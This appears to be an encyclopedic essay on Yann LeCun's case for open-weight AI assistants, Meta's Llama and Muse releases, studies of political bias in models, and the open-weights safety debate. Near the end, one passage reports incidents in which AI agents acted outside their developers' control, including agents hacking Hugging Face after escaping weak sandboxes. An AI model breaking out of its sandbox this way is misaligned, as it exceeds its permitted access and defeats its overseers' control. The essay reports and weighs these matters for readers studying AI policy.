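# Yann LeCun's argument that AI assistants must be open to keep information diverse

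## LeCun's argument and the comparison with a free press

Yann LeCun is a computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind most current AI systems. Since 2023 he has argued that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants. He concludes that these assistants must be built on open models, which anyone may download and alter. Otherwise, he fears, a handful of companies will decide what everyone gets to know. He usually compares this to the press, where a democracy relies on having many newspapers rather than a single unbiased one.

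LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He joined Meta, then called Facebook, in 2013 to create its research laboratory FAIR, and became the company's chief AI scientist in 2018, according to his statement to a US Senate committee, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023). In November 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025) reported that he planned to leave and found a company. He is now executive chairman of that company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and a professor at New York University. He made most of the statements below while Meta employed him, and Meta's reasons for releasing models were partly commercial, but he has continued to make the argument since he left.

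### Assistants, base models and open weights

An AI assistant is a conversational product, such as ChatGPT or Meta AI, that answers questions and acts for a user. It is built on a base model, a large general system that a developer trains at great expense on an enormous body of text. During training, the system repeatedly predicts missing words while a program adjusts billions of numerical parameters, called weights, to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a much smaller set of data to change its knowledge, language or behaviour.

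Training a model takes hundreds of specialised chips and costs tens of millions of dollars, according to a May 2023 New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald. Anyone who already has the weights can build on them for a fraction of that cost.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so others can download, run and fine-tune it. Open source AI, in the strict sense, also requires that the code and information about the training data be free to use and change. A closed model is available only through its owner's service. LeCun and Meta have often said "open source" where "open weights" would be accurate. Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta's Yann LeCun isn't buying the AI doomer narrative* noted in September 2023 that Meta kept the training data of its Llama 2 model closed, and LeCun later conceded the point about Meta's models in general. Open weights are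 enough for most of his argument, since a group needs the weights but not the original data to fine-tune a model. Without that data, though, the group has to guess what slant the model has inherited.

### Five premises

LeCun makes the argument most fully in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024. Fridman brought up criticism of Google's Gemini model, which had produced historically absurd pictures, such as Black soldiers in Nazi uniform, and asked why LeCun thought open source was the answer. LeCun's reply rests on five premises.

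1. AI assistants will mediate all of people's interactions with the digital world.
2. No assistant can be unbiased, because people disagree about what bias is.
3. Democracies have dealt with the same problem in the news by having a free and diverse press.
4. A good base model is so expensive and difficult to train that only a few companies can do it properly.
5. If some of the best base models are open, groups of every kind will fine-tune them into assistants that differ from one another.

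The claim about mediation is a forecast. LeCun pointed to smart glasses that answer spoken questions about a building or a menu, and he expected dialogue systems to replace search engines. He gave no figures. But his argument would still apply if most people came to rely on assistants for most, rather than all, of what they look up, as long as there were few assistants to choose from.

LeCun accepted that some facts are indisputable, but he argued that on other matters an assistant cannot satisfy everyone. A model picks up the biases of the text it learned from, which offends some people, and the techniques that developers use to remove those biases offend others. Bias, he said, is "in the eye of the beholder". Fridman suggested that the left-leaning politics of technology workers might be to blame. LeCun disagreed and attributed the problem to the customers, because a large company cannot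 risk offending too many of them. It therefore makes its product "safe, whatever that means", which it cannot do to everyone's satisfaction. This argument establishes that no single assistant will *seem* fair to everyone, which is a weaker claim than that every assistant is slanted, though LeCun moves between the two. The weaker claim is probably enough for his purpose, because a public that distrusts its only source of information is badly off whether or not the distrust is deserved.

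LeCun said people want free speech and a diverse press because getting all information from a single source goes against the whole idea of democracy. He gave science as another example, since it advances when people argue for different opinions and a consensus then forms.

Taken alone, this comparison supports having many assistants but gives no reason to make them open, since newspapers compete without sharing their articles. The case for openness comes from the cost of training. If only a few firms can afford to train base models, there will be only a few sources of assistants unless those firms let others build on their models. An open base model is like a printing press that anyone may borrow. The analogy is imperfect because a base model, unlike a printing press, already reflects views from its training data.

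LeCun lists individual citizens, government bodies, charities and companies among those who would adapt open models. He says the resulting assistants would differ in language, culture, value systems, political opinions and technical ability in particular fields. His examples include an assistant that lets a publisher's customers get answers from its books and one inside Meta that answers employees' questions about the company. Both would be useful, but neither would add to the diversity of opinion. Much of the variety he promises is of this practical kind, which is the easiest to deliver.

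### "Enables" and "the only way"

LeCun concludes from these premises that open models make a diversity of assistants possible and that nothing else can, but he seldom distinguishes the two claims. For example, within a few minutes of the same interview, he agreed with Fridman that open source is "the only way" out of the bias problem and that it "enables diversity".

The modest conclusion follows fairly directly from what he says about cost and fine-tuning, since a group that could never pay to train a base model can pay to adapt one. Evidence is needed to show whether groups will do so, and whether the resulting assistants will differ in more than language and subject matter.

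LeCun's claim that openness is "the only way" to have diverse assistants is true only if no other route leads to them. At least two others are possible. More companies and governments could train their own base models, or the owners of closed models could let customers adjust them far more than they do now. LeCun answered the first of these in a keynote at the United Nations in June 2026, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). He allowed that a number of countries can build language models, but said that the results are "good, they're not great" and that people will eventually use whatever system is best. This reply narrows his claim to say that openness is the only way to have diverse assistants that people will choose over the leading closed ones. It also means that open base models have to keep up with closed ones, or the assistants built on them will go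 unused for the same reason.

LeCun's best reply to the case for closed models that users can adjust is in an interview with TIME of 26 January 2024. He said that people around the world will help to train or fine-tune a system only if it is a widely available open platform rather than a proprietary one. He gave Wikipedia as a precedent, saying that no company on the West Coast could have produced it. The argument is convincing for volunteers, but less so for businesses and governments, which routinely pay to customise proprietary software.

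### Llama 2 in India

LeCun's favourite examples concern language. In the Fridman interview he described talking with "the founder of Infosys", the Indian technology company, who was funding a project to fine-tune Llama 2 to work in all 22 of India's official languages. He also mentioned a former colleague, Moustapha Cissé, whose start-up wanted models that work in Senegal's local languages so that people could get medical information in a country where doctors are scarce.

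In a smaller Indian project, the makers of Kan-LLaMA took the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, trained it further on text in Kannada, one of the 22 languages, and then fine-tuned it. They used a technique called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, and so needs far less computing power. They did not need Meta to take an interest in Kannada. "I love this," LeCun wrote of the release in *Yann LeCun Tweets*, calling openness the only way for AI to serve highly diverse languages, cultures and values.

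This is good evidence for the modest conclusion, at least about language, but it is weaker evidence about values. A model that has learned Kannada may still give the same answers about religion or marriage in Kannada as it would in English, and neither the post nor the interview includes a test of this.

It is unclear what became of the 22-language project. LeCun named neither the project nor its founder, and when he discussed India again in June 2026, he cited a different example, BharatGen, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, a report from the VivaTech fair in Paris. He listed it with Swiss and Emirati efforts as national models already in use. If a country trains such a model from scratch, it gains its own assistant without borrowing anyone's weights, which counts somewhat against "the only way".

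### France, and a minimum of guardrails

LeCun told Fridman that he talked to the French government "quite a bit", and that it would not accept three companies on the American West Coast controlling the "digital diet" of all its citizens. He called such control a danger to democracy, however well-meaning the companies, and to local culture, values and language. This is his account of the French position, not a statement by the French government. His argument combines two worries, that citizens will hear too few voices and that those voices will be foreign. A government could address the second by fine-tuning a single national assistant and steering everybody towards it, but its citizens would then have no more variety than before.

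Fridman said the technology might divide people further if voters on the left and right each have their own model. LeCun answered that there must be limits, as there are limits to free speech. Open systems could have a minimum set of guardrails covering "basic things that everybody would agree on", such as not being dangerous or toxic, and each community would add its own rules.

LeCun would keep the minimum in place through a design he calls objective-driven AI, which he described as a blueprint for future systems. Today's language models produce one word after another, whereas an objective-driven system would search for the answer or plan that best satisfies a set of objectives. One objective measures how far the predicted result falls short of the task, and others, the guardrails, penalise harmful states at every step. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture given on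 28 March 2024, LeCun (2024) calls the guardrail terms "immutable" and proposes that everyone share them, while linguistic, cultural and interest groups fine-tune the base models to suit themselves.

So the assurance applies to machines that did not exist when he gave it. In the same interview he said that existing language models "are not controllable". At Davos in January 2025 he said that in the meantime Meta fine-tuned its models and had testers attack them before release. He admitted that this had limits, since a cleverly built prompt could still get around the training. He also did not explain what would stop someone who had downloaded an objective-driven model from deleting the guardrail terms.

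### How the claim developed

LeCun had made parts of the argument by May 2023. In the New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald, he asked whether people wanted every AI system under the control of "a couple of powerful American companies". This was a complaint about power and did not yet mention diversity. The same month, in Northeastern Global News' *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?*, he said that if language models were to hold all human knowledge, millions of volunteers, vetted as Wikipedia vets its contributors, would have to fine-tune them.

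The earliest clear statement linking AI assistants to openness seems to be a slide in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), prepared for a talk at MIT on 21 July 2023. Discussing whether AI research should be open or heavily regulated, LeCun wrote that if everyone uses AI assistants for everything in daily life, "the base models must be open", because control by a small number of companies is too dangerous.

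Before the Senate committee that September, speaking as Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun instead defended openness on grounds of safety, access and American leadership, and said that not every model can or should be open. He also wanted the United States to lead so that the foundational models would "represent and share our values". This is in tension with the diversity argument, because he was assuming that a base model carries the values of the place where it was built. If it does, fine-tuning would have to change many of those values to produce diverse assistants.

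Later in 2023 he made the cultural case in a public post addressed to Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, all of whom had warned of the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that regulating open models would give a few companies in the United States and China control of AI platforms, which would greatly harm democracy and cultural diversity. "This is what keeps me up at night," he wrote, as The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reported. In a January 2024 interview with TIME, he said that people need diverse AI assistants for the same reason they need a diverse press.

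At Davos a year later, he stated the strong conclusion most plainly. The World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* records him saying that a wide diversity of assistants "can only happen with open source" and, a few minutes later, granting that Meta's own models were "not really open source" in the technical sense. In February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, he described a different way of making the base model, in which data centres around the world would train it together, each using data that it could keep confidential, according to a report titled *Meta's Yann LeCun*.

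*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Daedalus*, does not include LeCun's argument about diverse information. He defends openness there on the grounds that science advances when researchers publish and check one another's work. James Manyika, a Google executive, had asked him about science, so the omission doesn't suggest he had abandoned the argument. By June he was again comparing AI assistants to newspapers, first at VivaTech and then at UN Open Source Week in New York. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed with him at the New York event.

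LeCun's core argument has hardly changed over these three years. He holds that assistants will mediate everything, that a few companies must not own them, and that openness is the remedy. His account of how the models become diverse has changed. In the Fridman interview, a company such as Meta supplies the base model and other people diversify it by fine-tuning. In the UN keynote, countries and institutions jointly train the base model through federated training, exchanging parameters while keeping their data at home, and fine-tuning comes afterwards. The Harvard slides already call for crowd-sourced training, an early version of this idea, and LeCun told the UN audience that he had been promoting the idea for almost three years but had failed to win over Meta's leadership. He now pursues it through Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues after leaving the company. The newer plan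 partly addresses the worry about a base model full of American values, but it also means that a great many of the world's assistants would be derived from one model.

At VivaTech LeCun also complained of a "monoculture" in the research methods of the leading AI laboratories. In his view, they hire the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them dares to try anything except larger language models. He thinks this approach will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he is betting on a different one at AMI Labs. This complaint is separate from his argument about diverse information, because laboratories that used the same method could still produce assistants with very different opinions, and those with rival methods could train their assistants on much the same text.

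## Meta's open-weight models and its Llama 4 statement on political bias

Many of LeCun's examples of what open models can do involve Llama, a family of models that Meta began releasing in 2023. Meta gave the first version to approved researchers that February, and the weights soon leaked. In July it released Llama 2 for both research and commercial use, under a licence that required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission. Llama 3 followed in 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. When it released Llama 4, Meta also announced that it was correcting a left-leaning bias.

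### Why Meta gave its models away

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, Fridman asked LeCun how Meta could afford to give away its models when it was buying hundreds of thousands of expensive chips to build them. LeCun replied that Meta earns its money from services that advertisers or business customers pay for. He gave the example of a pizzeria that pays Meta for a WhatsApp assistant to take orders and ask customers which toppings they want. Meta has to build the model for such businesses anyway, he argued, so it loses nothing by publishing the base model as well.

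Fridman objected that other firms could take the model and sell the same service. LeCun accepted this, but said Meta was relying on the huge number of users and customers it already had. If an outsider built something those customers wanted, Meta could buy it. He thought openness also brought Meta free help, since thousands of people had suggested improvements to Llama 2.

LeCun openly described Meta's commercial interest in his answer to Fridman, which goes some way towards meeting the obvious suspicion that his concern for democracy was a cover for his employer's business strategy. Meta also acknowledged this interest in the Llama 4 announcement, writing that openness is "good for developers, good for Meta, and good for the world". A policy can benefit both a company and the public, so Meta's interest doesn't refute LeCun's argument, but it does affect how long the policy is likely to last.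 His commercial reasoning applies to a firm that sells services built on a model, whereas a firm that charges for access to the model itself would lose sales by publishing the weights.

### What Meta said about Llama 4

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), published on 5 April, introduced two models, Scout and Maverick. In a short passage near the end, Meta wrote that all leading language models "historically have leaned left when it comes to debated political and social topics". It blamed the kinds of training data available on the internet. Its goal was to remove bias so that Llama could explain both sides of a contentious issue without favouring some views over others.

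Meta supported its claim of progress with three results:

- Llama 4 refused to answer fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3.
- "Unequal response refusals" made up less than 1% of its responses on a set of such questions. Meta did not define the term, but it presumably covers cases in which a model helps one side and turns away the other.
- Llama 4 answered with a "strong political lean" half as often as Llama 3.3, and about as often as Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI.

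The refusal figures are a poor measure of political lean, since a model can answer every question and still take the same side each time. The last result is more relevant, but Meta gave only a ratio, which would fit a fall from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%. Meta did not publish the questions, define a strong lean, explain who graded the answers or say whether the remaining slanted answers leaned left or right.

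Meta also did not explain how it had reduced the lean. In Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), Vaibhav Srivastav of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, described the usual methods. A developer can choose and weight the training data, reward preferred answers during fine-tuning, or write a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before each conversation. Meta described Llama 4's fine-tuning in general terms but did not connect any of the stages to politics. According to the *Meta Transparency Report* by the Stanford research centre CRFM, the company also withheld the names of its public datasets, its data-processing methods and its instructions to the people who produced training examples.

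Meta's choice of method matters to anyone who builds on Llama 4, because a change in training carries over to every assistant made from the weights, while a system prompt affects only the products that use it. The lack of detail also makes it hard for outsiders to check Meta's diagnosis, since a political lean can come from fine-tuning as well as from internet text.

### The reactions

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Axios that the statement was "a pretty blatant ideological play" for the Trump administration's favour. Gizmodo also linked it to attempts by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to win over the administration, hoping to avoid regulatory trouble. The timing makes this motive plausible but is not direct evidence of why Meta changed the model.

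Other critics disputed Meta's idea of bias. 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* contrasted the company's concern about left-leaning answers with extensive research showing that AI systems discriminate by race, gender and nationality. Jesse Dodge, a senior researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, questioned whether fewer refusals were an improvement, since refusing some requests is part of making a model usable by many people. Axios also cited a 2023 study by researchers at the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon University and Xi'an Jiaotong University, in which Llama gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers of the models tested. That study predates Llama 3.3, so it doesn't contradict Meta's figures, but it is some evidence against the statement that *all* leading models had leaned left.

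The most specific complaint came from GLAAD, an American LGBTQ+ rights organisation. In its tests that April, Llama 4 suggested conversion therapy, which attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, as an approach that "some individuals explore", and recommended several providers. GaySonoma's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy* (2025) noted that the answer included a warning that the practice was controversial. GLAAD considered the warning inadequate because all the major medical and psychological organisations have condemned conversion therapy, and presenting it as one side of a debate lends credibility to a falsehood. These examples show that the model could give such an answer, but not how often it did. Attributing the answer to Meta's new policy would require knowing how Llama 3.3 responded to the same questions.

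LeCun had predicted this kind of quarrel a year earlier, arguing that no assistant can seem fair to everyone. He also warned on the Lex Fridman Podcast that pushing a model too far in one direction makes it get facts wrong. GLAAD's complaint concerned both bias and facts. Meta wrote that it remained committed to "eliminating overall bias", which LeCun, its chief AI scientist, had called impossible. The Llama 4 statement gives the company's position, not necessarily his.

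Meta blamed bias on the training data, whereas LeCun also blamed big companies' fear of offending customers and of being investigated by Congress. If he is right, a company will adjust its model whenever it becomes afraid of offending different people, which is close to what Hanna accused Meta of doing.

### Whether users see a left lean

Whatever Meta's motives were, there is good evidence that Americans see a left lean in AI models. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford University and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as the death penalty, school vouchers and transgender rights, to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans then judged whether the answers were slanted, and in which direction.

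On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats in seven companies' models, though Republicans thought the slant was stronger. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* described Meta's models as left-leaning and placed them somewhere in the middle.

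These are perceptions, and Hall acknowledged that an answer people consider neutral may be factually wrong. But the questions mostly concerned conflicts of values that facts can't settle, and on such questions the agreement between the parties is hard to dismiss. That agreement supports Meta's description of the problem. The results give less support to Meta's choice of Grok as a benchmark, because respondents ranked xAI's models as the second most left-leaning. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reported that Grok was the most left-slanted model in a later run in the late summer of 2025. By this measure, Llama 4 could have matched Grok and still leaned well to the left.

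Two further findings complicate LeCun's case for many assistants with different opinions. When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and trusted them more. This took only a few words of instruction, which the owner of a closed model can add as easily as anyone. Hall also reported that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers more highly than slanted ones, even those slanted towards their own party. If people choose assistants on that basis, companies will have more reason to seem neutral than to offer a range of political views. Those who share LeCun's concern might reply that assistants can all seem neutral and still leave out the same things.

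### Outside tests of Llama

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares Llama 4 with other models. Anthropic makes Claude, a competing assistant, and used one of its own models to grade the answers, so it had an interest in the result. It wrote 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching the same topic from opposite political sides. Some requests asked for persuasive essays and others for analysis, stories or jokes. A model scored well for even-handedness if it gave both sides equally thorough and well-supported help. It scored badly if, for example, it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

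Llama 4 Maverick was even-handed in 66% of cases, the lowest score of the six models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's two Claude models 95% and 94%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 89%. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%, while Grok 4 hardly ever refused. This doesn't disprove Meta's figure of under 2%, because the two companies asked different questions, and models are probably more likely to refuse a request for a partisan essay than a plain question. The large gap between Llama 4 and Grok 4 conflicts with Meta's claim that they were comparable, though Grok 4 came out after that claim. The scores also don't show which way a model leans, so 66% does not mean that Llama 4 leaned left.

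Llama 4's low score depends partly on what counts as fair. Anthropic repeated the grading with GPT-5 on a sample of 250 prompts, and its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders, Claude and GPT-5, differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted vague replies as even-handed, such as those saying only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. Claude marked such replies down because they did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic's standard seems more useful for an assistant, but a company worried about offending people might well prefer the vague reply.

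Hall objected in Free Systems to AI companies grading themselves, which he compared to letting students mark their own exams. He was writing about Anthropic and OpenAI, but the objection applies equally to Meta's figures. Hall disclosed that he is a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), a test from outside the industry, placed a Llama model furthest to the left of the eight models it covered. It led them through 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over a union at work, and pressed them at each stage to commit to a position. Versions of Grok, GPT and Claude, three model families that were also under test, scored the replies from −100 for wholly conservative values to 100 for wholly liberal ones. Llama averaged 38.6, just above DeepSeek at 37.3, and Grok averaged −7.8. The graders gave a deliberately balanced reply about 15, so Llama was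 still well to the left of neutral. Grok was the least left-leaning model here, although Hall's respondents had seen it as the most left-slanted, so a model's rank depends heavily on how researchers question it and who judges the replies.

A single score for political bias can also mislead. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 43 models, including both Llama 4 models, to vote on bills in Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer a voter survey. They found that models that looked moderate overall often took strongly liberal positions on some issues and strongly conservative ones on others. A company could therefore move its model's average to the centre without making any single answer more balanced.

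Neither Anthropic nor Khetan and Khetan compared Llama 4 with Llama 3.3, so their results don't show whether Meta halved the rate of strongly slanted answers. They do show that Llama still did badly by some reasonable standards of political balance.

### The default and the weights

On the day of the release, Meta AI also began using Llama 4 in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram and on the web. Its users had not chosen the new political balance and would not have known about it unless they read the announcement. Meta, LeCun's own employer, thus held the kind of power he had warned against.

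But Meta published the weights on the same day, so a group that disliked the new balance could fine-tune the model to change it. It could also keep using Llama 3.3, since Meta can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. In August 2026, Meta's developer page *Llama 4* still offered the newer models for download and also listed Llama 3. People who rely on a closed model have no such protection when its owner changes or retires it. Open weights also let researchers put the same questions to the old and new models for as long as they like.

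Fine-tuning changes only the copy of the model that a group has downloaded. GLAAD could pay for a version of Llama 4 that always describes conversion therapy as discredited, but WhatsApp would still use Meta's version. To reach WhatsApp's users, GLAAD would have to persuade them to switch assistants. LeCun said that publishing a model costs Meta nothing because the company has an enormous user base. For the same reason, publishing it does little to weaken Meta's influence over what those users read.

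How much that influence matters depends partly on whether a model's default answers change people's minds. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment where voters discussed a policy issue with a model. On average, the voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position, but the whole effect came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Without that instruction, the researchers detected no effect and could rule out even a small one. This makes a modest shift in Llama's default answers look less alarming. However, the experiment did not test LeCun's concern, which is about people who get nearly all their information from assistants for years.

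### From Llama to Muse

Meta's commitment to openness became more conditional after Llama 4. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it open sourced. LeCun's plan to leave became public that November. In 2026 Meta introduced a family of models called Muse, and at first kept its main model, Muse Spark, closed.

Meta then partly changed course. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of a version of Muse Spark with downloadable weights on 15 October. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses about 42 billion at a time. Developers can fine-tune it, and Meta says it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. LeCun's argument depends on this kind of release, because he answered the case for national models by saying that people will use whichever system is best.

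The licence has "limited commercial terms", which Meta says will allow "many developers" to use the model for free. The announcement does not specify which developers are excluded. The terms may not affect a university or charity that wants an assistant in a neglected language, but a company hoping to compete with Meta AI would need to read them closely. Meta now also offers developers access to its models through its own service, the Meta Model API. If that becomes an important source of income, LeCun's 2024 argument that publishing the weights costs Meta nothing will no longer hold.

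Meta's stated reasons for openness also differ from LeCun's. In the October announcement, Meta promoted the model for coding and long, complex tasks, and wrote about people's freedom to run advanced models wherever they like, including at home. It did not mention democracy, cultural diversity or a range of political opinion. Meta has kept another model, Muse Wonder, closed, so groups that want to build on Meta's work still depend on the company to decide whether to open each new model.

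## Objections to the argument and LeCun's replies

LeCun's argument requires a steady supply of open base models that are nearly as good as the best closed ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks some models of that quality may be too dangerous to release. Other critics don't mind companies releasing them, but doubt that this would have the effects LeCun expects.

### Safety

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported. Microsoft then organised an open letter defending them, dated 24 July, which 235 companies had signed by early August. Its central argument, quoted in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), is that closed models can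 fail too, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". The signatories argued that open weights let many researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but later did. Anthropic did not sign, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business.

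Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he said it is very difficult to put guardrails on a released model or monitor its use, and that nobody can withdraw it. This permanence also benefits users, because Meta can't take Llama 3.3 away from people who prefer it to Llama 4.

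Amodei also doubted the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a sufficiently capable model might let someone prepare a biological attack quickly, whereas a defence takes years to develop and distribute. He wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological attacks and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably does what its developers intend. He welcomed proposals to exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

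LeCun did not say what should happen to a model that fails testing. If developers had to keep such models closed, and the most capable models were the most likely to fail, open models would always trail closed ones. He believes people will use whichever system is best, so a testing rule could defeat his plan even without a ban on open models.

LeCun has often answered calls for restrictions by comparing them to bans on the printing press. Kitson (2026) reports in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* that LeCun made the comparison at VivaTech in June 2026, after the United States blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. Those models are closed, so LeCun was defending access to Amodei's own products. He said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," which seems to leave room for the kind of testing Amodei wants.

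In November LeCun aimed the comparison at Amodei himself, in a reply on X to a video of Amodei speaking to the US Senate in 2023. In the video, Amodei said that a developer who releases a model loses all control over it. LeCun wrote that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal". He likened this to the Ottoman Empire banning printing in Arabic to keep control of religious dogma (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*).

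Amodei had already denied the charge in his July statement, writing that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using such models would shield companies like his from competition, but said this had never been his goal. His denial doesn't settle what his motives were, and Anthropic does have a financial interest, because a business that adopts an open model may stop paying for Claude. But LeCun was wrong to treat a warning as a request for a ban. In the part of the testimony that the press quoted, Amodei described the danger of uncontrolled release and did not ask for a ban.

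LeCun has a better case when he says that people have exaggerated the dangers before. He traced Amodei's warnings back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019, when Amodei was a research executive there. OpenAI at first withheld the model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. According to 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the quarrel, Cornell researchers later rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at 6.91 out of ten for the full model and 6.72 for a version half its size, which OpenAI had released in August 2019. So holding back the full model prevented very little. This is a reason to test such fears before acting on them, as Amodei also proposes, but it is weak evidence about models seven years more advanced.

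In 2024 LeCun said that language models gave no real help to people trying to build weapons. That may have been true of the models at the time, but nobody can assume it is true of later ones. The tests Amodei proposes would show whether it still holds.

LeCun remains unworried by recent incidents in which AI systems acted outside their developers' control, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test models. He may well be right about the cause. However, everyone who downloads a model with public weights has to build their own sandbox, and LeCun himself says that many of the leading laboratories don't understand security.

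LeCun's strongest reply is that the concentration of power through proprietary AI is "a much bigger danger than everything else", as he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast. This reply doesn't require capable models to be harmless, so someone could accept everything Amodei says about released weights and still agree with it. Deciding between the two men means weighing a slow loss of independent information against the risk of a catastrophe, and they disagree about how large that risk is. They are closer on policy than their language suggests, since LeCun told the Senate in 2023 that not every model should be open.

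### Who trains the base model

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, thinks Meta's kind of openness does too little. In August 2026 Zuckerberg published an essay promising everyone a personal superintelligence. Goertzel shared the goal but replied that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system. He argued that people gain access but no power if everyone's assistant runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licences, an arrangement he called "home ownership in a company town" in a passage quoted by Shimabukuro.

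Open weights answer part of this, because a group can run a downloaded model on its own computers. But the group must still follow the licence. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), a company that earns more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta to use Muse Spark Open in its products, and the conditions extend to models derived from it. The group also had no say in what the model learned.

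LeCun now makes much the same point in a statement on the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page, where he writes that open weights alone do not let people take part in training the base model: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." In 2024 he was content for a few companies to supply the base models.

The few companies are also different from the ones LeCun had in mind then. Lambert, who follows open models closely, wrote in October 2026 that Muse Spark Open and Beam, from the American company Reflection, had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without those two, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He still placed Muse Spark Open behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

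The best Chinese models are also not far behind the closed American ones. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei attributed this partly to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. He wrote that distillation can bring China's leading developers to within a few months of America's. Many companies that distill models publish the weights, so the crackdown he wants on large-scale distillation might leave open models further behind.

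According to Lambert's ranking, a group that wants the best open base model will have to use a Chinese one. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in 2025, LeCun wrote that the news was open models catching up with closed ones rather than China catching up with America. That fairly describes the technology, but the developer's country matters to anyone worried about what information reaches the public. Fridman had pointed out to LeCun that the Chinese government heavily censors pictures of the Tiananmen Square protests, and a developer working under that government may leave such subjects out of the training data. LeCun himself warned in his UN keynote against a few proprietary systems from the American West Coast and China. Under an open licence those systems would no longer be proprietary, but developers in the same few places would still control their training.

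Lambert also found that developers adopt Western open models far more readily than Chinese ones of the same size and performance. Fewer assistants will therefore be built on Chinese models than the Chinese models' lead in quality would suggest.

### Project Tapestry

LeCun's answer to the concentration of training is Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched in April 2026 with him as chief science adviser. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, on a meeting of about 30 researchers and partners in Paris that May, describes how the federated training should work:

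1. The project sends a shared base model to each participant, such as a national laboratory or a university.
2. Each participant trains its copy further on its own data and its own computers.
3. It returns the resulting changes to the weights and keeps the data.
4. Reviewers examine the changes, and the project merges those they accept into the shared model. It keeps a record of each contribution so that it can later undo any one of them.
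5. The project sends out the improved model, and the cycle begins again.

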